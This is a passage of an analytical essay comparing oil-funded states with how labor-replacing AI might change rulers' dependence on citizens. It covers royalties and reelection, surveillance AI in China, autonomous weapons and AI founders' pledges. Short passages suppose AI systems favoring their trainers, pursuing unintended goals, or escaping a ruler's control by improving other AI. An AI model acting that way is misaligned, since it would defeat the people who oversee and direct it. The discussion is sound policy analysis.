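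The study's headline figure is larger. In a town with weak institutions (one standard deviation below the average), a one-standard-deviation increase in royalties raised the chance of reelection by 6.46 percentage points. That is about 22% of the average rate, which was only 30% because it included elections in which a term limit barred the mayor from running. Where institutions were one standard deviation above the average, royalties had no significant effect. But the estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in royalties means about 70 times as much royalty income, so an ordinary rise in the oil price would help a mayor much less.

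Mayors in towns with weak institutions seem to have used royalties mainly for patronage. In the weakest towns, 10% more royalties led to about 0.5% more administrative spending and 0.25% more public employees per person. A one-standard-deviation increase in royalties also raised turnout by 1.5 points, perhaps because local party workers brought supporters to the polls. The mayor's party also seemed to spend more on campaigns, but that result was not statistically significant. In a 2010 survey, people in towns with weak institutions were more likely to report being offered favors or goods for their votes if their town received more royalties.

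Extra royalties didn't raise health and education spending more in weak towns than in strong ones, which suggests that voters weren't rewarding better services. The royalties also didn't reduce the number of candidates or the quality of the main challenger. Brollo and colleagues had found less educated challengers in towns with larger federal grants, so royalties and grants may have different effects.

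The study is much stronger evidence about royalties than about institutions, because the formula assigned royalties, but not taxes, more or less at random. Towns that collect more tax are often richer, and Bhavnani and colleagues got similar, though less precise, results when they used GDP per person in place of taxes. Wealth could therefore explain some of the difference. People who pay more local tax may also watch their mayor more closely, which could explain some of it too.

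In another test, mayors gained less from royalties where more local councils oversaw education, public security and urban planning. The number of councils is closer to a measure of oversight, but the test covers only two elections, and some towns may have created their councils after the money arrived.

The data end in 2012 because a national law passed in 2013 required towns to spend royalties on education and health, which made it much harder for mayors to use the money for their own benefit.

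### Norway, Botswana and Venezuela

Norway's civil service dates to at least 1680, and its constitution to 1814. By the time the country found oil in the 1960s, Karl writes, it hired officials solely on merit, had practically no corruption, and paid for a welfare state from a broad range of taxes. The officials who negotiated with oil companies knew little about oil, but they didn't need the money and could take their time. They could also adapt existing rules. Earlier disputes with foreign companies over Norway's waterfalls guided its policy on oil licenses, and the maritime safety agency treated an oil rig as an unusual ship.

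Norway still overspent at first. Public spending rose by 17% in 1976, and foreign debt reached the highest level of any OECD country until then. But the government virtually stopped borrowing between 1978 and 1981, and it had repaid most of the debt by 1983. It also kept taxing its citizens, to an extent that no other oil exporter in Karl's comparison matched. As taxpayers, Norwegians therefore still had reasons to watch the budget and leverage over it.

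Norway's oil fund came later, and it looks more like a product of the country's institutions than the cause of their strength. In 1974 the finance ministry reported to parliament on how to use the oil wealth, and in 1983 a committee proposed a fund from which the government would spend only the return after inflation. Parliament created it in 1990, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The history*. Under an act of parliament, the finance ministry is responsible for the fund and the central bank manages it, according to the Norwegian Government's *Government Pension Fund Global (GPFG)*. In 2017 the government lowered the return it expected, and so the amount it planned to spend yearly, from 4% of the fund to 3%, according to NHH's *When Norway rewrote the fiscal rule*.

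Norway was already rich when it found oil, so its wealth could explain its success just as well as its institutions. Botswana was very poor when it became independent in 1966, a year before it found diamonds, but it already held competitive elections. A 1967 law gave mineral rights to the national government instead of the chiefdoms, and the government later became an equal partner with De Beers in the main diamond company. Mehlum and colleagues report that Botswana has had the world's highest growth rate since 1965 and that diamonds make up 40% of its GDP.

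The Botswana Democratic Party governed for 58 years. The *Journal of Democracy* credits it with prudence and says voters happily reelected it. Kujenga Amani's *Democratic Governance and Electoral Transitions in Botswana* (2025) instead calls the system in those years a façade of democracy. By 2024, lab-grown stones had hurt the diamond industry and unemployment had reached 28%. Satisfaction with how democracy worked had fallen to 30% of citizens, from 70% a decade earlier, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Democracy's gems in Botswana*. The ruling party fell from 38 seats to 4 in that October's election, Daily Maverick (2024) reported, and the president conceded.

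The ruling party's defeat showed that Botswana's voters could remove the government, at least by 2024. But the party lost during a diamond slump, so diamond income may well have helped it win for so long. Botswana's institutions made the party leave office when it lost, but it is unclear whether they stopped diamond money from entrenching it before then.

Venezuela had much weaker institutions when its oil industry began. Juan Vicente Gómez, who ruled as a dictator from 1908 to 1935, gave foreign companies generous contracts, and the modern state developed around the oil money. Venezuela still became a democracy in 1958 and remained one for about four decades, which suggests that weak institutions at the start do not decide the outcome.

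### Oil and the fear of taxation

Thad Dunning's *Crude Democracy* (2008) argues that oil gives elites more to lose by giving up power, but also makes them less afraid that voters will tax them. Dunning argues that this reduced fear can matter more in very unequal societies, where the rich would otherwise face the heaviest taxes.

Suppose a country has a total income of 100, of which the rich earn 70, and voters in a democracy would spend 30 on public services. A flat tax to fund this spending would cost the rich 21. Oil revenue of 20 would cut the total tax bill to 10 and their share to 7. But if the rich would have received half of the oil money under a dictatorship, they also lose that 10 under democracy. Democracy then costs them 17 with oil and 21 without it, so oil makes democracy easier for them to accept.

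In a more equal country, where the rich earn only 20 of the 100, democracy costs them 6 without oil. With oil, it costs them 12, because they pay 2 in tax and give up 10 in oil money. Here, the same oil gives them more reason to oppose democracy. The example assumes that voters use the oil money to reduce taxes and don't ask for more spending.

Venezuela fits the argument fairly well, since oil paid for much of its government and the rich paid little tax. Other oil producers in Latin America, a very unequal region, also became democracies, but they had democratic neighbors too. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) cites a study by Sarah Brooks and Marcus Kurtz which found that the level of democracy in neighboring countries helps predict a country's own. It is hard to tell how much of Latin America's record comes from inequality and how much from having democratic neighbors.

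By Dunning's reasoning, this protection depends on the oil money continuing. When Venezuela's oil revenue fell in the 1980s and 1990s, the government had less to spend on the poor, and conflict returned over who should pay.

### Private and state ownership

Ownership may also matter. In *Oil Is Not a Curse* (2010), Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal compared five former Soviet republics that had oil or gas and similar institutions when the Soviet Union collapsed. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan kept their industries under state control, Azerbaijan brought in foreign partners, Kazakhstan sold much of its industry to foreign companies, and Russia sold most of its oil industry to domestic owners. Jones Luong and Weinthal found that private domestic ownership was associated with stronger fiscal institutions (the rules for taxing, budgeting and saving).

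They argue that a private owner wants to know in advance how much tax it will owe, and a government wants reliable revenue from a company it doesn't run, so both gain from negotiating written rules. If the government owns the company, officials can move money between the company and the budget without such rules. Karl came across an extreme case in Venezuela, which nationalized its oil in 1976. Three ministries claimed to oversee the new state oil company, and an official from one of them later phoned Karl to ask where the company submitted its accounts.

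State ownership didn't cause this kind of confusion in Norway, which also had a state oil company, Statoil. Civil servants supervised it alongside private companies that paid corporate tax. When the danger of borrowing too much became clear, the government stopped Statoil from borrowing in its own name.

A government can build strong fiscal institutions without becoming more accountable. Russia reformed its taxes and, in 2004, began saving oil revenue in a fund, while its government was becoming more authoritarian. Private ownership in Russia also depended on the ruler's permission. At about the time the fund began, the government broke up Yukos, a large private oil company, and a state company took over most of Yukos's assets.

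Private ownership can also leave the public with a small share of the revenue. Swenson and Schmoll report that a consortium led by ExxonMobil received 85.5% of the revenue from its oil project in Guyana through 2021, while the government received 14.5%. Anger about the contract helped a new populist party finish second in the 2025 election.

### Guyana's fragile democracy

Guyana was an insecure democracy when ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015. By one widely used index, it was about as democratic as Botswana had been in 1967 and much less democratic than Norway was in the late 1960s. Its score has declined since 2018.

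Swenson and Schmoll blame Guyana's electoral rules and ethnic divisions for this. About 40% of citizens are Indo-Guyanese and 30% Afro-Guyanese, and each of the two traditional main parties draws most of its support from one of these groups. Parties win parliamentary seats in proportion to their votes, but the presidency goes to whichever list wins the most votes. The president faces few constraints, so the losing party gets almost no share of power.

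Guyana's government lost a vote of no confidence in December 2018. The constitution required an election within 90 days, but the government didn't hold one until March 2020. Its allies then tried to change the results in the most populous district. President David Granger gave up power only after five months of foreign pressure and a ruling by the Caribbean Court of Justice.

Granger's party had rigged elections decades before the discovery of oil. Most of the 11 people Swenson and Schmoll interviewed thought the crisis had deeper causes than oil, and a former auditor general said it would have happened without it. Swenson and Schmoll also found little sign that oil money was paying for repression or patronage. Police spending had grown more slowly than the overall budget, and the public sector's share of employment had risen only from 22% in late 2017 to 23% in early 2021.

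The employment figures end little more than a year after oil production began, which is too soon to rule out patronage. Both parties also knew that the winner of the 2020 election would control the first large oil revenues. In Robinson and colleagues' model, a politician works harder to keep office when he expects more income from it. Some interviewees accepted that oil may have been an added incentive. Swenson and Schmoll make a good case that oil didn't create Guyana's problems, but it could still have made them worse.

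### When the institutions themselves weaken

Good institutions at the start may not last, partly because the windfall can damage them. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006) write in *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* that badly governed countries suffer a "double resource curse" if resources also make their institutions worse. Bhavnani and colleagues measured taxes in 2000, before most of the royalties arrived, because oil money can weaken a government's ability to collect taxes.

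Venezuela had held competitive elections for 40 years when Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998. Botswana had been independent for only a year when it found diamonds, so a long democratic record doesn't explain why the two countries turned out differently. Chávez strengthened the presidency and weakened the courts, and high oil prices in the 2000s helped him pay for popular social programs. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, grew more authoritarian as the economy collapsed. Venezuelans could not vote Maduro out, and the United States removed him by force in January 2026.

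Rules about the money itself can be even easier to change. Guyana's 2019 law creating its oil fund strictly limited spending. A new government loosened the law in 2021 and sharply raised the limit on withdrawals in 2024. A government with a parliamentary majority can usually rewrite such rules, much as Alaska's legislators stopped following their dividend formula. Norway's parliament could also rewrite the rules for its oil fund, so the fund's safety depends on voters and parties continuing to want the limits.

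Norway has also relied less on oil than many oil states, so its institutions have been tested less. When Karl wrote, oil provided almost 20% of the Norwegian government's revenue, compared with about 90% in Iraq today. Alaska relied on oil for most of its state revenue for decades and remained democratic, but it is part of a much larger country that has its own courts and elections. No country with institutions as strong as Norway's has relied almost entirely on rent from oil or AI companies, so nobody knows how well such institutions would withstand it.

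## What changes when the resource replaces workers, officials and soldiers

Every oil state so far has relied on people to staff its ministries, courts and army, and some of them could refuse to do what the ruler wanted. AI that could do their jobs would leave a ruler much freer than any oil monarch, so some writers expect it to be worse for ordinary people than oil was.

### The case that AI would be worse

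Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made this argument in their April 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They observe that states build schools and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and that technology companies give engineers free meals and laundry because good engineers are scarce. If machines did the work, neither kind of spending would earn a return. Many parents would still want human teachers, but the government would have no economic reason to fund schools.

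Drago and Laine also expect this problem to last longer with AI than with oil, because AI doesn't run out. The prospect of oil running out gives the rulers of oil states some reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them. A country that taxed its AI companies to give everyone a basic income might also fall behind countries that didn't.

Drago and Laine cite Eibl and Hertog's finding that threatened oil rulers built welfare states, but they don't think people could count on a ruler made rich by AI to do the same. A ruler who pays people off has no economic reason to invest in them, and he might return to repression. AI could also help him spot nearly every serious threat, while cheap autonomous drones could make an armed uprising hopeless.

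The claim about surveillance and drones matters most. A family with a good clinic may not care why the ruler built it. Oman kept its services after the rebellion, which doesn't fit the worry that a ruler will stop sharing. Cutting them might have given opponents a cause to organize around. But this protects people only if opponents can still organize, so AI that made resistance hopeless would also make services easier to cut.

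The invented ruler described earlier illustrates how this could happen. From revenue of 1,000, he spent 10 on repression, which left a 25% risk of overthrow, and another 20 on welfare, which cut the risk to 5%. If automated repression still cost 10 but left a risk of only 2%, and welfare still removed four-fifths of the risk, buying both would leave a risk of 0.4%. Repression alone would then be worth 0.98 × 990, or about 970, to him, while both together would be worth 0.996 × 970, or about 966. He would cancel welfare, although he was as rich as before. With revenue of 10,000 he would keep it, because the added safety would be worth more to him than the 20 it cost.

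*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve people largely because they need those people to pay taxes, staff the security forces and run the legal system. A government can't do too much harm to the communities its soldiers and police come from, and individual officers can refuse orders. Officials and judges also use their own judgment when they apply the law. If AI wrote and interpreted laws, people might need another AI to understand them.

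A government might automate these jobs to save money or keep up with rival countries, without any plan to oppress anyone. Some governments would also value the extra control, because machines that worked as intended wouldn't take bribes, build their own power bases or object on principle.

In Drago and Laine's account, a small group profits from the machines. Kulveit and colleagues think even politicians could lose control, as they come to rely on advice and administration they can't check. In the milder version of this future, people might be rich and safe, with excellent public services, but have little influence over the government. Citizens of the Gulf monarchies already receive a share of the income but have little say in how they are governed.

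Redistribution could even weaken people's position. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state that paid everyone's living costs would have economic leverage over them. An Iraqi who loses a ministry job can take worse-paid private work, but someone who lost a state payment in a fully automated economy might find no work.

### Oil and AI compared

The table compares what a ruler needs in a typical oil state with what he would need if AI and robots could do most work.

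| What the ruler needs | Oil state | Labor-replacing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on citizens' earnings | Few | Few |
| Buyers | Foreign customers and open shipping routes | Fewer, if machines can make what he wants |
| Skilled workers | Few in oil, many elsewhere | Very few |
| Officials | Many | Few |
| Soldiers and police | Many | Few |
| Physical supplies | Wells, pipelines and ports | Chips, energy, data centers and repairs |
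| Foreign allies | Often, for protection | Often, for chips and perhaps protection |
| Trust in the technology | Little | A great deal |

An oil ruler has little use for most of his oil until he sells it, as Iraq found when the Strait of Hormuz closed. Robots could build a palace or a weapon for their owner directly. Drago and Laine imagine AI owners trading land, energy and computing power among themselves while ordinary consumers gradually drop out of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US GDP, and most consumers get their money from work, so this would be a large change.

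If machines were cheaper than people everywhere, citizens would also have much less chance of finding work abroad. Oil may make people unnecessary to their own ruler, but employers in other countries still want them. More than seven million Venezuelans left as their economy collapsed, and many found jobs abroad and sent money home. The loss of that option may be the most important economic difference between oil and AI, because no oil boom has ever reduced the value of labor worldwide.

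The ruler would still need chips, electricity, and people or robots to do repairs. A few companies, mostly in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States, dominate the production of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. The governments of those countries could therefore have some influence over a ruler who buys from these companies, as Britain had over the Gulf sheikhs it protected.

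A foreign company that rents AI to a ruler over the internet could cut him off in minutes. An embargo would hurt him slowly if he owned the chips, because chips keep working for years.

### Whether the ruler can trust the machines

Oil works the same way for whoever owns it, but an AI system's behavior depends on its training, and the system may favor whoever trained it or pursue goals that nobody intended. A ruler who replaced his army with machines would have fewer soldiers to fear but would need to trust the machines and the people who build and maintain them.

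Automated forces could make a ruler's position safer or more fragile. A coup normally needs many participants, any of whom might refuse or inform on the others. With automated forces, a usurper might need far fewer. The ruler could therefore have a much smaller winning coalition, made up largely of technicians, and an even stronger reason to keep them happy. The methods oil rulers use to keep soldiers loyal, such as dividing the forces and appointing relatives, might also work on technicians.

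*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the US military own the software that coordinates its drones, so that it doesn't depend on the decisions of a company's chief executive. Government ownership would solve that problem, but the public would then have to trust the officials in charge of the software. Developers could train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide, but a ruler who controlled the training would have little reason to allow this.

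AI could also change whom a ruler depends on before it replaces any soldiers. The political scientist José Kaire, interviewed in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026), notes that one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the commission that oversees China's AI sector. If AI produces a new elite that owes its success to the leader, he can use that elite to weaken older rivals. Kaire doesn't think anyone knows yet how far this has gone, but it resembles the way oil income seems to free dictators from relying on their colleagues.

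Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that even authoritarian states may be unable to control AI. The law holds persons responsible, but an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be deterred by punishment, so its actions may be neither legal nor illegal. This argument is about legal concepts and offers little evidence that a government has lost control of an AI system. Courts can also punish the company that owns the system, if they can find the company and enforce the judgment.

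An AI that could do every job could presumably also design weapons and improve other AI systems, so a ruler might find it very hard to control. If he failed to control it, it would no longer matter whether he had meant to share the wealth. The comparison with oil applies only if someone stays in control of the AI.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps a government control its people comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of government contracts for facial-recognition AI with data on local protests, public demands and threats since the early 2010s. It found that police agencies bought more of this AI after unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a rise in purchases of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter.

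It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so the places with the most AI may also have the most protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether a local protest happens too. The study tested whether weather that favors unrest had less effect where the police already had more AI. The main estimate was:

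effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × *A*

In areas with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation improvement in the weather for protesters increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock of AI was one standard deviation above average, the same improvement increased unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less. The effect of weather fell by about half where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, although cameras without AI had no clear effect.

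AI bought by other government departments made no clear difference either. This suggests that police use of the technology reduced unrest, and that the result doesn't just reflect better local government. But the police chose where to install it, so other differences between these areas could explain part of the result. The main estimate was also only just distinguishable from zero.

Police agencies that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of those they hired worked at desks. AI seems to have replaced some patrols while increasing the need for people to analyze what the system found. The government still relies on officers, but on fewer of them.

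Companies that won police contracts after unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half. Some were commercial, and the companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Older forms of repression, such as restricting travel, damage business and reduce a ruler's tax revenue, but surveillance contracts seem to have helped at least one industry. AI might therefore make repression more attractive even to rulers who still need productive citizens, though growth in one industry doesn't show that surveillance is good for the whole economy.

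Beraja and colleagues' results are good evidence that AI already helps a government suppress some unrest. But the facial recognition systems they studied reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by a quarter, which is far from making revolt impossible, and the researchers don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Newer AI can also read messages and documents, so the results don't show how well future systems would work.

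### Mass armies and the vote

Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive to their people partly because they needed them as soldiers. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on an online forum, makes a similar argument about weapons. Armored horsemen were expensive to train and equip, which favored aristocracies. Guns later made large armies of ordinary people effective, and rulers needed the support of those people to win wars. By this logic, robot soldiers could let rulers do without that support.

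Some extensions of the vote fit this account. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them. In 1971 the United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. Both governments had other reasons to act, but conscription made it harder to justify denying people the vote.

Rulers who needed mass armies didn't always give people a real say in government, however. One reader of the forum essay objected that pikemen and guns had ended the dominance of armored horsemen by about 1500, centuries before most European men could vote. The Soviet Union conscripted millions of people without giving them a meaningful choice in elections. A ruler's need for soldiers, like the need for taxes, seems to give people leverage only if they can refuse, which is hard for a conscript who expects to be shot for deserting.

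Democracy has also survived the end of mass armies in many countries. Britain and the United States ended conscription decades ago, and Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948. These cases count against the idea that people would lose the vote as soon as the state stopped needing them to fight. But volunteer soldiers and police officers can still refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and no country has tested what happens when the government doesn't need people to carry out that order.

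### Autonomous weapons in late 2026

The war in Ukraine shows most clearly how far armies have automated. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS. But hitting one target with a small drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Drones have moved many soldiers away from the fighting, but armies still need them.

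Ukraine has a strong reason to reduce its need for soldiers. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs machine operational realities from Ukraine's frontline* reports the then defense minister's figures of 200,000 soldiers absent without leave and two million men evading mobilization. In late 2025, armed ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* describes a later operation. But in an earlier one, in December 2024, people still steered the ground robots by remote control. Ukrainians who refuse to fight have leverage over their government, but their refusal also gives it more reason to replace them.

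Until recently, AI mostly guided drones through the last stage of an attack, after a person had picked the target. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that people had programmed it to fly to a gas station, where it chose its own final target, probably propane tanks, but hit a wall. Its targeting computer was an ordinary Nvidia module that costs a few hundred dollars, and Russia can get these modules through resellers. Export controls may therefore slow the development of the most advanced AI without keeping simpler autonomous weapons from a determined government.

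Armies expect to rely more on AI. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group for fiscal year 2027, up from the $225 million it provided when the group began in late 2025. An internal Pentagon memo has since set deadlines for creating an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

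International rules on autonomous weapons are further behind. A UN meeting in September ended with a weakened report, but a record number of states backed negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). In November governments agreed to start developing rules, without deciding whether the rules would be binding. The convention that governs these talks covers armed conflict, and its amended text excludes riots and similar disturbances. So even a binding agreement might not stop a ruler from using autonomous weapons against protesters.

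A machine that can destroy a fuel tank may not be able to govern a city. Police have to find out who organized a protest, question witnesses and tell a protester from someone walking home. Some readers of the forum essay argued that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. Others replied that a ruler who needed the mine but not the people might be willing.

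Soldiers sometimes refuse to use extreme violence, as some did in Libya in 2011, so autonomous weapons would most help a ruler who wanted to use it. A ruler who depends on taxes also loses income if he kills or drives out workers. If AI replaced workers as well as soldiers, it would remove both restraints.

### How much AI has replaced so far

As of December 2026, AI agents can often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Studies this year have given mixed evidence on whether AI is reducing the hiring of young people. Even if it is, that is very different from an economy that doesn't need workers. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of US GDP has gone to workers for more than a century. If AI were replacing most work, that share would have to fall a long way.

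In China, facial-recognition AI seems to have reduced the need for patrol officers, but people still analyze what it finds. In Ukraine, ground robots have replaced some infantry, but people steered at least the early ones by remote control, and most drone strikes still need a crew. No government can run its courts, ministries and police without people. Claims that one soon will be able to are forecasts, and we can't infer from progress in software how soon robots will be able to repair a power line or make an arrest.

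The order in which AI replaces people could also matter. If it replaces soldiers and police first, a ruler would still need taxpayers but could coerce them more easily, as Peter the Great taxed Russian peasants without giving them a say. If it replaces ordinary workers first, he would need less from taxpayers but would still depend on his soldiers, like an oil monarch today. Drago and Laine's worst case requires AI to replace both groups. Until then, people would keep some leverage that they could use to secure legal rights.

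### Objections to the comparison

Workers can have power over a ruler even when the ruler needs few of them. Iran's oil industry employed only a small part of the workforce, but when its workers went on strike in late 1978, they cut off the country's oil exports and helped bring down the Shah. If AI did 95% of the work in an economy, the people doing the rest might still be able to bring the whole economy to a halt.

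But this leverage may not help anyone else. The ruler could pay the few essential workers very well and ignore everyone else, or spend heavily on machines to replace those workers. Iran's oil workers joined a mass movement, but a small, well-paid group of chip engineers might prefer to protect its own position.

Doubts about the resource curse also apply to the argument that AI will be like oil. Oil's effect on democracy is uncertain outside the Arabian Peninsula, and researchers disagree about whether oil makes people less healthy or worse educated on average. Some of the examples are weak too. *The Intelligence Curse* cites the poverty of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has more than $24 trillion in untapped minerals. But untapped minerals give a ruler no income, and the country has suffered long wars, so its poverty is weak evidence of what a government does with a large income.

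Drago and Laine could reply that oil's effects were limited because oil rulers still needed soldiers, officials and foreign buyers. If so, a weak resource curse wouldn't be very reassuring about AI. But the oil record then can't confirm their forecast, because no oil state has had the features that would make AI worse than oil. Their case depends mainly on reasoning about incentives and on how well machines eventually replace people, and evidence from oil can test only part of it.

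## Reasons AI wealth might be shared more widely than oil wealth

A ruler who no longer needed his people might still look after them because he wanted to help. This would cost him very little, since AI could make him far richer than any oil monarch and also make food, housing and medicine cheaper. The companies that could one day collect this wealth also now operate mostly under governments that voters can remove, and those governments could claim part of it while voters still have leverage.

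### When welfare costs the ruler almost nothing

The invented ruler described earlier paid for welfare only when the added safety was worth more to him than the money. Suppose machines now do his policing, so that repression costs 2 and leaves a 5% risk of overthrow. Adding welfare still costs 20 and cuts the risk to 4%.

| Revenue | Payoff with repression alone | Payoff with repression and welfare |
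|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 × 998 = **948** | 0.96 × 978 = 939 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 × 9,998 = 9,498 | 0.96 × 9,978 = **9,579** |

A ruler with revenue of 1,000 would not spend 20 on welfare, but one with revenue of 10,000 would, because the same small gain in safety protects ten times as much money. Welfare becomes worth paying for once revenue passes about 1,920. That threshold would fall if AI made welfare cheaper. At a cost of 10, even the ruler with 1,000 would be slightly better off paying for it.

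The richer a ruler is, the less welfare spending has to reduce the risk of revolt to be worth its cost. With revenue of 10,000, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points. With revenue of one million, 0.002 points is enough. A ruler with an immense income might therefore fund good schools and clinics even if they were only slightly likely to prevent a revolt.

But if welfare doesn't lower the risk at all, the ruler never pays for it, because it reduces his payoff by 19 whether his revenue is a thousand or a trillion. So the argument from abundance works only if people remain at least slightly dangerous to him and welfare makes them less so. A ruler who thought like Sultan Said would expect schools to make people more dangerous, so he wouldn't build them however rich he was.

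Eibl and Hertog's comparison of oil states suggests that money made rulers more generous mainly when a mass movement gave them a reason to be. Equatorial Guinea's government could have paid for clinics about as easily as Oman's did, so being able to afford welfare does not seem to be enough to make a ruler provide it.

AI also wouldn't make everything cheaper. It could lower the price of a diagnosis or a lesson, but it can't make more land, and data centers need a lot of electricity. If the owners of AI bid up the price of land and electricity, a family's rent and heating could cost more even as its medicine became almost free.

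### A ruler who cares a little

Fear isn't the only possible motive. Suppose a ruler with income *R* gives away *s* and keeps the rest, choosing *s* to maximize:

ln(*R* − *s*) + *a* × ln(*s*)

Here *a* is how much he cares about everyone else compared with himself. The logarithms reflect the idea that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has a lot. He keeps giving until another dollar would be worth as much to him in his own pocket as in theirs, which happens when 1/(*R* − *s*) = *a*/*s*. He therefore gives away:

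*s* = *aR* / (1 + *a*)

If the ruler cares about all other people together only a hundredth as much as he cares about himself, *a* is 0.01. With an income of $10 trillion a year, he gives away $99 billion. That is $300 a year each for 330 million people, or $9,900 each for 10 million. Even this slight concern for others could let people in a small country live quite well, though people in a large one would get very little.

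The altruistic ruler gives away a constant share of his income, about 1%, so his gifts grow as he gets richer, whereas a frightened ruler spends only what it takes to prevent unrest. If AI multiplied the altruist's income by ten, each of the 330 million people would get $3,000, and falling prices might let that buy considerably more than it does today.

The formula flatters him, however. In it, giving nothing would be infinitely bad, so a ruler who cares at all must give something. A more realistic version counts what people already have. If their own income is *b*, and he maximizes ln(*R* − *s*) + *a* × ln(*b* + *s*), he gives:

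*s* = (*aR* − *b*) / (1 + *a*)

The ruler now gives nothing once *b* reaches *aR*, which is $100 billion here, or about $300 per person. If people had nothing, he would give them something, but not much.

AI wealth might be shared widely if one or two of the people who control it care a great deal about sharing. If ten people each had an income of $1 trillion and nine kept everything, the tenth could still provide $2,400 each for 330 million people by giving away 80%. Relying on one unusually generous person seems safer than relying on ten ordinary ones. But if the owners compete, those who reinvest everything will grow their wealth faster than the generous owner, who may end up with a small share of the total.

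People sometimes help creatures that can neither pay nor threaten them. Some give up meat out of concern for farm animals, and donors pay for research into the welfare of wild ones. But most people keep buying meat from factory farms because it is cheaper and they like it. This suggests that sympathy for the powerless is real, but that people often set it aside for fairly small savings and conveniences.

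### What AI founders have promised and paid

Judged by their promises, some of the people getting rich from AI care far more than the ruler in the example. Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Someone who gives away 80% of what they have has an *a* of 4, which is 400 times the ruler's. When the founders announced the pledge in January 2026, Forbes estimated that each was worth about $3.7 billion (Fortune, 2026), which would have made the pledge worth about $21 billion in total. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts it at $112 billion at the price at which Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. The pledge grew with the founders' wealth because it is a fixed percentage, like the altruist's gift in the formula.

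The founders are not obliged to fulfill their pledges, which the company describes in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They haven't decided when they will give or to whom, and they can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering, so it is too early to tell whether they will give the money.

The company itself put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It also matches shares that employees pledge to charity, at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. About half the staff take part. Canelakes calculates that the fund, the employees' pledges and the match totaled about $144 billion that day, excluding the founders' pledge.

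OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held a stake in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. That made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. The foundation awarded about $41 million in grants that year, or about 0.025% of its assets. US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion in this case, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation.

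That comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation received its stake in October 2025 and had started that year with only $14 million. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, March 2026) described how the foundation was starting to use its new resources, and its giving has since sped up. Over eight months it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It had earlier committed to spend $25 billion but set no time frame, Fortune (2026) reported. At that rate, it would take almost 17 years to approve $25 billion in grants.

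Earlier generations of rich people have not set a very encouraging example. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, as saying that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Soskis expects AI donors to give faster, however, because they believe the technology is both dangerous and full of promise. Some already have a record of giving. Coefficient Giving, through which the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away their money, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. Other money may sit for years in donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on to a charity.

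Even if every promise were paid in full, the sums would be small next to what people earn. Anthropic's $144 billion, its founders' 80% and the OpenAI Foundation's stake add up to around $430 billion. Divided among 330 million Americans, that comes to a single payment of about $1,300, roughly a week's pay for a typical full-time worker. If the money stayed invested and paid out 5% a year, each person would get $65 a year, compared with the $1,200 that Alaskans received in 2026. The shares would be worth much more if AI replaced most labor, but the promises as they stand couldn't replace many wages.

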